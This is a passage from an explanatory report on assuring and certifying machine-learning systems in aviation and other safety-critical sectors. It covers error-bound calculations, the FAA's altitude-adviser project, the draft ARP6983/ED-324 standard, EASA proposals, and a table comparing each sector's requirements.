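The cart's detector missed people in 2% of 10,000 held-out pictures. The bound's second term is 0.012, so the detector's true miss rate on pictures from the same source is at most about 3.2%. The bound is loose because it holds for any model and any error rate. Reducing the second term to five in a million would take about 60 billion pictures. The zero-failure formula requires only 600,000 encounters, but the detector must not miss anyone in them.

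Both calculations assume that the test examples come from the conditions in which the machine will work, so developers have to describe those conditions well. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that definitions of the operating domain are central to EASA's approach, but that developers have no further guidance on how to write them. This is a serious gap, because a bound calculated for the wrong domain does not apply to the machine's actual operating conditions.

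### The FAA and the altitude adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead of general guidance. One involved a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-risk (level D) example in which the pilot always decides.

Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its training process, along with the results of tests against the requirements. The FAA then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy its existing rules. Darren Cofer, who co-wrote Bezzecchi's paper, works for Collins, so the paper's favourable assessment of the project isn't independent.

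The example is also a much easier case than a person detector. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so its developers can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any input. A person detector's developers have no algorithm that gives the right answer for every picture of a warehouse aisle.

The FAA wants evidence about the finished model. Applicants should measure how closely its output matches the data, its expected error and the confidence in that estimate, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. They should also cover its behaviour outside the operating domain and show that the data span all valid inputs. Showing that the data span all valid inputs is feasible when the inputs are a few numbers, such as weight and altitude, but not when they are camera images.

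### The draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that both the FAA and EASA could accept. It covers a model's development from requirements and data through training to installation on the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and his co-authors report that the FAA worries the draft focuses too much on the development process and not enough on the resulting model.

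Underspecification supports the FAA's concern, because it means that evidence about the process can't replace tests on the exact model in the aircraft. But a regulator also needs evidence about the process, because tests drawn from incomplete data will miss whatever the data miss, and an assessor might find those gaps by checking the process.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft standard whose first issue covers only supervised learning that takes place before deployment. The draft excludes aircraft uses above level C. For ground systems in air traffic management, it goes one step higher on each scale than EASA would accept in 2024, so a developer of such a system who followed the draft might still not satisfy EASA.

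The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. SAE and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due later.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal was to follow in 2026 to adapt the framework to each area of aviation. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in September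 mentions only the first proposal.

In June 2026, EASA also published a proposed new issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no person present, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The September paper also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, a point that applies well beyond aviation. EASA wants the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to recover, which Uber's operator in Tempe did not have.

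### Requirements by sector

The table compares the main documents as of December 2026. "Learning after release" means the model changes its own parameters while in use. If a document has no specific rule for this, the last column describes how it treats changes or monitoring.

| Sector | Document | Status | Evidence required | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General functional safety | IEC 61508-3 | 2010 edition | Failure rate within the SIL, and a justification for AI above SIL 1 | No separate treatment; the same advice against AI applies |
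| General functional safety | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance from 2024; successor in draft | Tests of data, model and system, with limits or a backup for the AI | Advice on changes in the data |
| Machinery, EU | Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, with an outside assessor for self-evolving safety functions | Allowed within set limits, with outside assessment |
| Cars, worldwide | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, published in 2024 | Safety argument based on requirements, data and tests | Safety measures during operation |
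| Cars, US | Federal safety standards | In force | Manufacturer's own certification | No prior federal approval of updates; recalls for defects |
| Cars, EU | Type-approval rules | In force | Documents, audits and tests before sale | Authority must agree to updates that affect the approval |
| Aviation, EU | EASA's 2025 proposal and concept papers | Not final | Data quality, generalisation, robustness and a defined operating domain | Guidance so far centres on models trained before use |
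| Aviation, US | FAA agreements on individual projects | In use | Measurements on the finished model and its data | First approvals only for models that stay fixed |
| Aviation, joint | ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Checks from data to installed model, up to level C in aircraft | Excluded from the first issue |
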